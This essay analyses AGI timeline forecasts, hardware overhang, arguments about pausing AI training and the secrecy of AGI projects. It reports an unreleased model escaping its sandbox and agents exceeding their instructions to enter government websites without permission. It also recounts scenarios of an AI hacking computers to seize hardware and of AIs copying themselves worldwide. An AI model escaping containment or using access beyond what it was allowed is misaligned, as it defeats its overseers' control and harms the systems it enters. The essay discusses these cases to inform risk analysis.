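| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Steadily falling cost of computing | About 2010 on a supercomputer, 2020–2030 on a $10,000 machine |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Performance doubling about yearly | 2020s, on a $1,000 machine |
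| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | Exponential growth in computing per dollar | 2023, on a $1,000 machine |
| Legg, 2009 | – | Exponential growth in computation and data | Most likely 2025, expected value 2028 |
| Cotra, 2020 | 10¹⁶, for a brain-sized network | Cheaper chips, more spending, better algorithms | 2052 (median) |

### The trick that never works

In 1999, Yudkowsky wrote that the most realistic estimate for a seed AI's takeoff was 2020. By 2021 he thought this kind of forecasting was worthless, and he explained why in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

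His main argument expands on his point from 2008 that the hardware AGI needs depends on what its programmers know. Let H(t) be the computing power available in year t, K(t) what researchers know about building minds, and R(K) the computing power they need to build AGI with that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when H(t) first reaches R(K(t)). Forecasters can graph H but not K, and they know almost nothing about R, so a date calculated from H alone depends on guesses about K and R.

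R could vary enormously. Someone with an unlimited computer and no understanding of intelligence could rerun evolution, which by one estimate would take about 10⁴³ operations. Someone who knows about gradient descent needs perhaps ten orders of magnitude fewer. Yudkowsky was confident that someone who really understood minds could build one that used less computation than a brain. Neurons fire slowly, so the brain has to do many things in parallel. A fast chip can do the same steps one after another, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one.

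He compared forecasting AGI from the brain's computation to predicting that it would arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts, roughly the power the brain uses. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that figure to be useful in a forecast, and he thought they used computation just as differently.

The argument explains well why the earliest date was wrong. By 2004 several supercomputers had passed 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1988 estimate for the human brain. Virginia Tech built one for about six million dollars by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers. No AGI followed, because nobody knew what program to run.

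Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He argued that her calculation sets a rough limit on the date of AGI rather than pinpointing it, as he had also argued in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On his account, if a known method would work given enough spending, then once a project can afford it, AGI should arrive by that method or a cheaper one, and we don't need to know which. Cotra's report had made the same point about other paradigms, but she still treated her median as a central estimate, not an upper limit, because other obstacles might cause delays.

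In the notation above, the reply is that R can't be higher than what a working method requires. Yudkowsky answered that nobody knew the method would work. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled to the size of a brain would stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to the GPT design was a strong contender.

Karnofsky has done better on this point. Yudkowsky can point out that developers added reinforcement learning and longer thinking to the GPT recipe, but they added these to a large trained network, and anyone who had relied on his guess to predict the next five years would have been badly surprised. He also used mixture of experts as an example of how a technique that needs less compute could make Cotra's numbers wrong. He said he did not mainly expect it to succeed, but leading models now use it.

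Yudkowsky was right about a different weakness, Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. He pointed out that, by this logic, methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2 with about twice the compute. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it would have taken dozens of times as much.

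### Scoring the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson, between 2008 and 2013, contains many smaller claims that events have since tested. Judged individually, these claims don't show a clear winner.

| Claim | Held by | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Entering knowledge by hand, as Cyc did, is a promising route to AI | Hanson | Wrong |
| Brain emulation will probably come before other human-level AI | Hanson | Looks wrong |
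| AI successes come mostly when hardware gets cheap enough for old methods | Hanson | Largely right |
| A desktop computer from 2008 could run a human-level mind | Yudkowsky | Undemonstrated, and a poor guide to what followed |
| AI designs will converge, so that one project's improvements help others | Hanson | Right |
| Separate AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Yudkowsky | Disputed |
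| AI will need the knowledge that people have accumulated | Hanson | Right for language models, wrong for Go |
| About ten insights, or fewer, are missing | Yudkowsky | Unclear |

Hanson made serious errors. He thought it slightly more likely than not that emulations would come first, but they seem about as far away now as they did in 2008. His faith in Cyc, a project in which people typed in knowledge by hand, also weakens his best success. He expected AI to need a vast stock of content, and language models do, but they learn it from human writing. Some readers think his general outlook implied that deep learning could not work, because he expected each skill to need its own engineering.

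Yudkowsky was most wrong about hardware. He estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could probably run on a 2008 desktop, and maybe on one from 1996. The 2012 network AlexNet owed much of its success to graphics chips, which let its builders train a far larger network in about a week than they otherwise could have. Someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 would have been very surprised by this, and by how rapidly training compute grew afterward.

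Yudkowsky's defenders have two replies. The first is a thought experiment in which somebody sends the transformer paper back to 2008. They expect that researchers would have made quick progress and soon bought more computers, so the idea was what had been missing. This is less convincing now that we know the transformer's advantage grows with compute, because the paper would have helped much less with the compute researchers had in 2008. The second is that a laptop can run a decent language model, which suggests that thinking takes little compute and only the search for the right parameters takes a lot. This reply has some merit, but the models that fit on a laptop have been much weaker than the best ones of their day, and a laptop can't train them. Yudkowsky had also expected an AGI to learn while it was thinking, without a separate training phase.

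It is harder to say which man was right about whether AIs can share what they know, because the evidence gives both some support. Developers can average the parameters of two networks and get a working network, or attach a vision model to a language model. But averaging generally works only if the two networks shared their early training, and companies often train a new model from scratch instead of reusing the old one.

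The claim about insights is even harder to judge. A large language model has a simple design, which sounds like Yudkowsky's few deep ideas. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has credited GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3 to hundreds of small changes, which sounds like Hanson's view. People still can't agree on how the prediction turned out, so it was too vague to be much of a forecast.

Yudkowsky has admitted part of his error. In September 2021 he said that deep learning in the 2010s had scaled up and generalised sooner and faster than he had claimed when arguing against Hanson. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he added that he had meant to set only a minimum on what AI designs could do, and that AlphaGo, AlphaZero, GPT-2 and GPT-3 had made him realise he had half forgotten this. He sees the surprise as a further move in the direction he had argued for, towards general systems that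 need little tailoring to each field. That is a fair account of their generality, but it leaves out the hardware they needed.

### The method and its consequences

None of these forecasters predicted that gradient descent on very large networks would win. That would have been hard to foresee, because there was not yet a standard way to get better answers by using more computation. In 2007 the best entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the outputs of 107 models. A modern engineer would train one big network instead, but Yudkowsky recalls that wider networks did not help much at the time and deeper ones did not work. He thinks only a handful of leading neural-network researchers could have foreseen the change.

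Moravec came closest in print. In 1998 he wrote that learning would matter more as computers grew, because programmers couldn't adjust programs with many parameters by hand. He expected "big computers at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the one in each robot, to process large training sets and produce settings for the robots to copy. This is much like how companies now train a model once and run it many times. Legg committed himself further by founding a company. Cotra wrote in 2020, when deep learning already dominated the field, so she can claim credit only for expecting it to continue.

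Moravec and Kurzweil shared Yudkowsky's assumption that a small team could build AGI. Both measured progress by what a $1,000 computer could do. If AGI had to wait until such a machine could run it, a small team could afford to build it as soon as anyone could. Moravec dismissed supercomputers, asking why anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available cheaply. But the expense could make sense because, as he himself noted, an AI can be copied, so a single expensive training run can supply any number of users. Cotra, by contrast, expected a spending boom, with training runs costing a billion dollars by 2025.

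Kurzweil extended his graph to 2049, when he expected a $1,000 computer to have ten billion times the power of a brain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why the trend would stay the same once machines as clever as people, and much faster, were designing the chips. Kurzweil replied that the machines' research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky seems to have had the better argument, because a trend that human designers produced need not continue at the same rate under different designers.

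### Were the extrapolators right for their own reasons?

Deep learning has supported one of Moravec's two reasons for his forecast, that AI improves at about the pace at which researchers get faster hardware. His other reason was that human-level AI would arrive when cheap machines matched the brain's speed, which he estimated in 1998 at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. A single H100 chip is ten times as fast as that, if we treat an instruction and a FLOP as roughly equal. But a computer running at Moravec's figure would need some 160,000 years to perform the training run for Grok 4. If AGI arrives in the 2020s, it will have come from an amount of training that his calculation left out. He also relied on computers getting cheaper rather than on companies spending more.

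Survivorship bias makes the forecasting record look better than it is. We remember Moravec and Kurzweil partly because the dates they predicted are close to the present. In 1974 Moravec thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the necessary computing power in about ten years, and later in the 1970s he thought a smaller effort could do it in about twenty. Both dates depended on funding that never came, but anyone judging a forecaster generously can still choose the best of several forecasts. Yudkowsky cites a joke by the writer Charles Platt that experts always place strong AI thirty years ahead, and Cotra's median forecast fitted the joke. Karnofsky disputed how well past forecasts fit this rule, and he thought Moravec's 1988 forecast was impressive compared with the usual alternative of ignoring the subject.

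Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses an analysis by John Crox to compare the assumptions in Cotra's report with later data. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who updated her model in 2023, expected effective compute (physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They came close on spending and the price of computing. However, they assumed that algorithms improved by about 30% a year, while Crox's figure is 200%. That difference accounts for roughly three quarters of the shortfall in their forecast, measured on a logarithmic scale.

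Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image-recognition networks in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years because she thought progress on a transformative system would be slower than on a narrow test.

With Crox's inputs, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in 2030 instead of 2043. Astral Codex Ten concludes that one bad number spoiled an otherwise excellent forecast. That explanation may be too simple, because Ho and colleagues also estimated a threefold yearly gain, and Whitfill's objection could greatly reduce their figure. If algorithms improved more slowly, AI has advanced faster than Cotra forecast for some other reason, perhaps because her anchors overestimated the compute required.

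The extrapolators still did better than most people who answered similar questions. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that AI researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027, though it could do so by 2024 at the latest. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in prediction contests, estimated in 2022 that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost $100 million, a figure companies passed well before 2030. Extrapolating from a graph of computing power was a crude method, but it led people to expect something large.

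### Where the forecasters stand now

Legg's forecast has hardly changed. Fortune (2025) reports that he has given 2028 as his median for decades. The Decoder reports that in Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg*, he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would match even exceptional human achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. A system that met only the first definition could count as a success or a failure for his 2009 forecast. In 2024, Kurzweil repeated his date of 2029.

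In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040. Astral Codex Ten says it is probably even earlier now, and puts the current range of opinion at the late 2020s to the 2040s. Yudkowsky had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s because either deep learning would succeed early or something better would replace it. The same article finds no such change of paradigm since 2020, and so far early success for deep learning looks more likely.

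Yudkowsky still declines to name a year, apart from a half-serious bet at even odds that AI will have killed everyone by 2030. In 2025 he said that his critique of Cotra was clearly correct in retrospect, and that it is better for forecasters to admit "I don't know" than to publish wrong numbers.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who has argued for much shorter timelines, sees his work as building on Cotra's. He once replaced the inputs he disagreed with in her spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky objected that if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters must be choosing inputs to fit their intuitions. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people often fit models to what they already believe.

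## Is there a hardware overhang, and would a pause create one?

Moravec and Kurzweil forecast AGI from computing power and expected the software to follow soon after the hardware. If the software came much later, the world would have a hardware overhang, meaning far more computing power than current AI methods use. Developers could suddenly exploit it if they found a new method or a limit was lifted. Writers on AI risk have used the term for three different worries. The oldest is that hardware improves faster than theory until someone finds the right algorithm, and AI then advances suddenly. Another is that a cluster big enough to train a model can then run a vast number of copies of it. The most recent is that a pause in AI training would let unused hardware accumulate, so that progress would jump when the pause ended. Evidence about one of these worries often has no bearing on the others.

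### Chips waiting for an algorithm

In "Hard Takeoff", a post from his 2008 exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined an AI running on a thousand processors. It can improve itself, but so slowly that the changes it already has in mind would take fifty years. It then breaks into poorly defended computers across the internet and gains several orders of magnitude more hardware, which greatly speeds up its progress without any new idea.

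Hanson doubted that a hand-written AI would take off like this, but by 2011 he accepted that something similar could happen with brain emulation, which requires scanning, modelling and cheap computing. If cheap computing comes last, the first emulation is slow and expensive, and rivals have time to catch up while prices fall. If scanning or modelling comes last, computing is already cheap, so the first team to succeed can run many copies at once.

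*Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010), by Carl Shulman and the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, argued more generally that the longer AGI software takes to develop, the cheaper computing will be when it arrives, so a late AGI could have a more abrupt takeoff than an early one. People who think software is the bottleneck usually expect AGI late, and many of them worry less about it for that reason. In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute used the term "computing overhang" for plentiful cheap hardware already being available when the software arrives, and pictured AIs copying themselves across the world's hardware until they outnumbered people.

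The philosopher Nick Bostrom included hardware overhang in his theory of takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014). He modeled the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill put into improving a system, divided by how hard the system is to improve. A hardware overhang makes the system easy to improve for a while, because its owner only has to add machines.

All these versions require that, when someone learns how to build AGI, the available computing power (H) far exceeds what AGI needs (R). The early writers had good reason to expect this, since H had grown exponentially for decades and nobody was using much of it for AI.

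### How developers used up an overhang

Something like a classical overhang did exist in 2017, when the transformer was introduced. OpenAI released GPT-3 three years later, having trained it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 8,000 times as much as the transformer's inventors had used in their experiments. Hardware that could have trained GPT-3 was already on sale in 2017. The inventors' P100 chips peaked at about 10¹³ FLOP per second, so ten thousand of them running at 30% of that speed could have finished the training in about four months.

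The right algorithm had therefore arrived when far more hardware was available than anyone was using for it. Developers still took three years to increase their training runs enough to use it, because they had to learn how to spread a run over thousands of chips and persuade somebody to pay for it. The classical argument usually assumes that a successful team can use more computing power immediately. An AI that steals computing power might be able to do that, but the people who built GPT-3 could not.

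Since then, developers have been buying chips about as fast as manufacturers can supply them. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that the total computing power of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest training runs have grown a little faster, at fivefold a year, so they have been taking up a growing share of the total. There is also little sign of idle machines. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

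A hardware overhang can exist even though today's chips are already in use. If someone found a method that needed a hundredth of the computation, the owners of those chips could switch to it. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold gain in efficiency equals 2.9 years of growth. Someone who expects a brain-like AGI to run on a single chip should think the present overhang is enormous.

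A small team would find the overhang harder to exploit now than in 2008. The spare computing power was then spread across offices and homes, where a small team's AI might have reached it. Most of the useful hardware is now in data centres whose owners are trying to build AGI. A small team with a hundredfold better method would have to compete with other customers to rent chips, or sell the idea to a company that already has them. Scattered home computers are a poor substitute, because a large model has to run across several chips that exchange data very quickly.

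### From one training run to half a million copies

The worry about copies follows from the costs of training and inference, and it gets stronger as training runs grow. By the formulas for training (6ND operations) and inference (2N per token), a cluster that trains a model on D tokens in T days can afterwards use it to produce

(6ND/T) ÷ 2N = 3D/T tokens a day.

The machines that trained a model on 15 trillion tokens in 90 days could use it to generate 500 billion tokens a day (3 × 15 trillion ÷ 90), or about 5.8 million a second. If each copy generates 10 tokens a second, which is faster than people speak, the cluster could run about 580,000 copies around the clock.

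The calculation assumes that the developer uses the whole cluster to run the model, and that the chips are as efficient at running it as at training it. They are often less efficient, because a chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory to write each token, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. Developers reduce the problem by processing many requests together. The formula also ignores the computation needed to relate each token to the rest of a long text, which can be large for an AI that works on one task for days. Tokens that the model reads count as well as those it writes, although reading is more efficient because the chip can process many tokens at once.

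Other choices matter just as much, as the table shows.

| Assumption changed | Copies |
|---|---|
| None | 580,000 |
| Chips are only a quarter as efficient at writing text as at training | 145,000 |
| Each copy runs at 100 tokens a second | 58,000 |
| Reinforcement learning doubles the total training compute, in the same 90 days | 1.2 million |

A reader's comment on AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by Zach Stein-Perlman, gives a cruder version of the gap. It estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and that running it takes about eight, so the training chips could run about 1,250 copies, each handling many conversations at once. The comment adds that tripling a model's size multiplies its training compute by nine but the compute needed to run it only by three. This assumes that the developer also triples the training data, as the Chinchilla result recommends.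 The number of copies the training chips can run then grows with the square root of training compute, so training with a hundred times the compute over the same number of days would take enough chips to run ten times as many copies.

In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) use the gap to argue against the hope that expensive AI will arrive gradually. They write that even if building the first AGI takes most of the world's best hardware, the developer can use that hardware to run many fast-thinking copies once training ends.

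They are right about the hardware, but a frontier developer already spends much of its computation running copies of its previous model. A new model therefore mostly improves an existing workforce, rather than taking the cluster's owner from no AI workers to half a million in a day, as Muehlhauser and Salamon pictured. How abrupt the change is depends on how much better the new model is than its predecessor, which can't be calculated from the number of copies the cluster can run.

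The 580,000 copies would also not be equivalent to 580,000 researchers, because AI research needs experiments, which would compete with the copies for the same chips. Reasoning models narrow the gap further, because they may write thousands of tokens before answering. If the best work on a problem takes a hundred times as many tokens as a quick attempt, the cluster can produce its best work only as fast as about 5,800 copies could produce quick attempts. That would still be a very large research staff by any AI company's standards, but only whoever has the cluster could use it. Someone who copied the model's parameters onto a machine with eight chips would have the same AI but could run very few copies of it.

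### The argument against pausing

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used overhang as a reason for getting to AGI sooner. He wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was a short time until AGI followed by a slow takeoff. One of his reasons was that shorter timelines would probably mean "less of a compute overhang". If AGI arrives while computing is scarce, its developers can't immediately run it at a huge scale. But he also suggested that leading developers might at some point agree to limit how fast their training compute grew.

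A month later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Overhang became one of the main objections to the pause. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argued that the overhang was plausibly small at the time and that a moratorium on large training runs would directly enlarge it.

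The fullest case that a pause would create an overhang came from Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). She pointed out that most proposals for a pause covered software but not hardware research, which is politically much harder to stop because graphics chips have so many other uses. The performance per dollar of these chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would increase 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year pause. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. Lifting it gradually would help, but the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than if there had been no pause.

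Belrose was concerned that a sudden leap would interfere with alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. Researchers learn by watching how a model misbehaves and correcting it, and they can use one generation of models to help align the next. A sudden leap would give them fewer chances to do either. During the pause, they could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought that theoretical work before GPT-3 showed how badly the field does without capable models to study.

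One of the arguments for this conclusion partly undercuts it. Belrose expects progress to be gradual by default because capabilities follow a power law in training compute, with sharply diminishing returns. The same power law limits how much capabilities could jump after a pause. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, training with 16 times as much compute after a ten-year pause would reduce the avoidable part of a model's loss by 39%. That is a substantial improvement, but if training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, ordinary growth would produce it in only 1.7 years.

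### What three years would add

The size of the leap depends mainly on whether companies keep buying chips during the halt. After a three-year halt in which only chip efficiency improves, a developer with the same budget can afford 2.3 times as much computation. But if the total stock of AI computing power keeps growing at Emberson's rate and the developer keeps its share, it has 36 times as much.

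| What grows for three years | Yearly factor | Total factor | Equivalent in normal growth of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3 | 2.3 | 6 months |
| All AI computing power | 3.3 | 36 | 2 years 3 months |
| The largest training runs, with no halt | 5 | 125 | 3 years |

Belrose's figures describe the first, milder case. The second is possible because companies could still buy chips to serve customers during a ban on large training runs, then use them for training later. But growth may already be slowing. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023.

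Better algorithms could make the leap larger. If small-scale research continued and made training three times as efficient each year, it would add a factor of 27 over a three-year halt, for a total gain of nearly a thousandfold once the growth in chips is included. That is probably too high, because researchers who can't do large runs would struggle to find ideas whose value appears only at scale. Still, a ban on only the largest runs could lead to a much larger leap than a ban on AI research in general, because algorithms would keep improving.

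### Catching up or carrying on

Stein-Perlman framed the dispute around what a developer does after a pause ends. The developer might return almost at once to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at the old rate from where it stopped. He thought the truth lay somewhere in between, but he did not know where.

One formula covers both of his possibilities. Suppose a halt lasts t years and developers recover a fraction k of the lost progress as soon as it ends. The leap is then kt years of progress, and the lasting delay is (1 − k)t years. For the three-year halt, counting only computation, k is about 0.17 if only chip efficiency improves and 0.74 if all AI computing keeps growing. The lasting delay is about two and a half years in the first case and nine months in the second. A critic can't consistently argue both that a halt would cause a leap as large as the halt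 itself and that it would make a country lose its lead permanently, because a leap that large would leave no lasting delay.

Stein-Perlman gave several reasons to think that k is well below 1. A developer learns from each training run, so its 10²⁸ FLOP run would go better if it had done a 10²⁷ FLOP run a year earlier. A halt would also interrupt the process by which AI progress leads to more progress. Better models speed up research, bring in revenue, attract investors and talented staff, and produce useful data.

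A pause would also reduce some of the hardware overhang it is supposed to create. AI companies are major buyers of the most advanced chips. If they could not train larger models for several years, chipmakers would have less reason to build factories, investors would put their money elsewhere, and fewer students would enter the field. These effects are slow, though. A halt of a few months would hardly change a chipmaker's plans, and even during a longer one, people using existing models would still create a great deal of demand for chips.

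So k probably falls as a halt becomes longer and broader. During a brief halt, nearly every input keeps growing, and developers catch up quickly afterward, but they have lost little progress. A long, broad halt would slow investment and research as well as training. The overhang argument is most serious for a halt between these extremes, such as a two- or three-year ban that has a fixed end date and covers only the largest training runs, while chip purchases and small experiments continue.

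How a halt ends therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. Stein-Perlman wrote that a limit might end suddenly because it expires, a court overturns it, government opinion changes, or a foreign rival's progress causes alarm. He recommended that anyone designing a limit on training compute decide in advance what comes after it, and suggested a limit that rises gradually. If the limit is permanent and nobody can evade it, the overhang does no harm because no one can use it.

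On this argument, a leap in capabilities after a pause is harmful if it leaves researchers less time with powerful models than they would have had otherwise. But even a developer with plenty of spare chips needs months to train a model, and more time to learn how to train the next one. If takeoff without a pause would have taken only a year or two, using up the overhang might take nearly as long. A pause also gains time if AGI would otherwise have arrived during it.

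### Are there precedents?

Few other technologies have advanced in a sudden jump after an outside event stopped their progress. The nearest case is the land speed record. The Second World War halted progress on it from 1939 until 1947, and rapid progress did not resume until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once private buyers could get them, drivers raised the record very quickly for two years, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend. Few people were trying to break the record, and little money was at stake.

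Policy halts fit the prediction even less well. The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became much more productive during those years, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become cheap. Biologists stopped experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974. Strict guidelines replaced the ban the next year, and some were later loosened, so researchers did not regain their old freedom all at once. The cost of nuclear power in the United States was falling in the 1960s and rose after safety rules tightened. Advocates of lighter rules hope to return to roughly 1960s prices, and nobody expects reactors to cost what they would if the old trend had continued for sixty years.

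This is moderately good evidence against a complete catch-up, but AI may be an exception. As a commenter on the AI Impacts blog points out, the bottleneck for most technologies is research into that technology, which stops during a ban. If the bottleneck for AI is computation, a ban may matter less, because computation keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models. The land speed record supports this objection, because its one burst of progress came from an input that had improved for other reasons.

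### Racing to use up the hardware

Even if a pause would create an overhang, it doesn't follow that developers should hurry. Yudkowsky and Soares call the case for racing a bad argument, mainly because nobody is close to knowing how to make AIs care about what their designers want. They doubt that racing would help people learn this, even if progress stayed gradual, and they doubt that it would stay gradual, because they expect intelligence to have thresholds. The change from chimpanzee to human abilities was gradual for those living through it, but far too quick for other animals to adapt. An AI that needed a large part of the world's computing power might be just clever enough to find better algorithms and chip designs, and a thousand AIs that were smarter than people and thought thousands of times faster could soon follow. They see a lot of room for efficiency, since a modern data centre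 uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb.

The comparison with a light bulb is weak as a forecast, as Yudkowsky himself argued when he mocked predictions of AGI based on the brain's 20 watts. But its logic is sound. If better methods remain undiscovered, running inefficient ones on every available chip doesn't remove the overhang, because the chips will still be there when someone discovers the better methods.

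They also accuse Altman of using the argument as an excuse, because he went on to build far more computing hardware. A company that believes AGI is safer when computing is scarce should not be trying to make computing abundant. But this inconsistency is at most evidence about Altman's motives, and the argument could still be right even though he didn't act on it.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* treats the question as a set of trade-offs. It considers separate overhangs in investment, hardware efficiency, software efficiency and the gap between training and inference, and estimates the fastest takeoff they could allow. If AGI is close, both raising investment and pausing work on software efficiency can make that maximum speed much higher, because developers can run more AI researchers when the takeoff begins. In this model, the spending boom since 2023 can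 therefore allow a faster takeoff, as a badly designed pause can.

### The halts of 2026

Developers tried short halts in 2026. In August OpenAI paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributed the pause to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level for cyberattack ability. Axios described this first halt as a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning.

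A second pause followed in September, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had gone beyond their instructions and entered government websites without permission. The company said it would resume training its most advanced models only when it was confident of having more safeguards (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates this pause from 20 September to 1 October. By then Altman was among the industry leaders calling for a slowdown, three and a half years after he had argued that shorter timelines were safer.

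These halts were too short to test the overhang argument. When training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows 5% in eleven days, and no outsider could distinguish a 5% increase from the other changes between two models.

Anthropic's delay was longer. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to alignment and other projects.

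*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that, in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the forecasting group thinks this is slightly too low.

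On those figures Anthropic recovers about 39 or 40 of the 42 days, so k is roughly 0.94. Hardware improves little in six weeks, so the recovery comes from the company's other research, which continues during the delay. When the training run starts in January, it can include whatever the researchers have learned in the meantime. The LessWrong user annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an "algorithmic overhang" and therefore proposes limiting how companies use new models internally instead of limiting training.

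The estimate comes from a model, not from observed events. It covers only the pretraining delay, so moving 100 people to other work could slow Anthropic further. It also measures something different from what Amodei had in mind. The next Claude may reach customers six weeks late, which matters to a company in a close race, even if the date of a later, more dangerous system hardly changes.

In the AI Futures Project's other estimates, the effect of a pause depends heavily on which activity a company stops. Amodei proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors, and committed Anthropic to trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model to estimate how long such a wait would delay superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all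 cognitive work.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays |
|---|---|---|
| Start one pretraining run six weeks late | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| Wait 60 days before using each new model for research | 126 days | Superintelligence |

Both waiting periods cause a delay more than twice as long as the wait, because the wait applies to every new model and slows the feedback from one generation to the next. The six-week delay happens only once and barely slows that feedback.

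A limit on computation could do more, but it would again raise the problem of what happens when the limit ends. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's computation from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. The company would keep its chips and use most of them for customers and safety research. In one of their illustrations, the share going to capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. If a government then lifted the cap overnight, the company could more than triple its research computation without buying more chips. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year gained to adopt a more durable policy.

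Lifland goes further and recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Belrose doubted that governments would ever agree to such a pause, and feared that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. That disagreement is mostly about politics and the difficulty of alignment, and a better estimate of the overhang would not resolve it.

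## Did AGI projects turn out to be secret?

A secret AGI project would be very hard to pause, because outsiders wouldn't know it existed. Yudkowsky wanted his team to work in secret in a basement. When he said in 2011 that his institute would keep its most important insights private, an audience member asked whether the team would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world. He said yes, and that the basement would have no windows.

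Hanson thought the secrets would get out. In the transcript he and Yudkowsky published, he argued that firms in all industries try to keep secrets and fail, partly because they accept leaks in exchange for other things they want. A software company that moves to Silicon Valley knows that its employees will leave and take what they know to other firms, but it accepts this because it also gains knowledge from people who join it from those firms. Firms make a similar trade when they send staff to conferences. Yudkowsky answered that a firm willing to spend a bit more money can keep its secrets, as America's National Security Agency does. He said he would generally prefer more secrecy because it favours small concentrations of intelligence, which made him feel slightly better about the outcome.

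They were arguing mainly about methods. A project can also hide its existence, its weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy of the model) or what its models can do. AI companies have been much more secretive about some of these than others.

### Would improvements stay inside one project anyway?

In 2008 Yudkowsky had given another reason to expect a project to keep its gains to itself, even without secrecy. He thought AIs with different designs would find it very hard to exchange what they had learned. Even two AIs running the same code would each form their own concept of an apple when they first saw one, then build further ideas on it, so their thoughts would in effect be written in different languages. They could develop a common language with some work, but if their architectures also differed, the job would be immense. The same barrier would apply to improvements in source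 code. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI built on different code.

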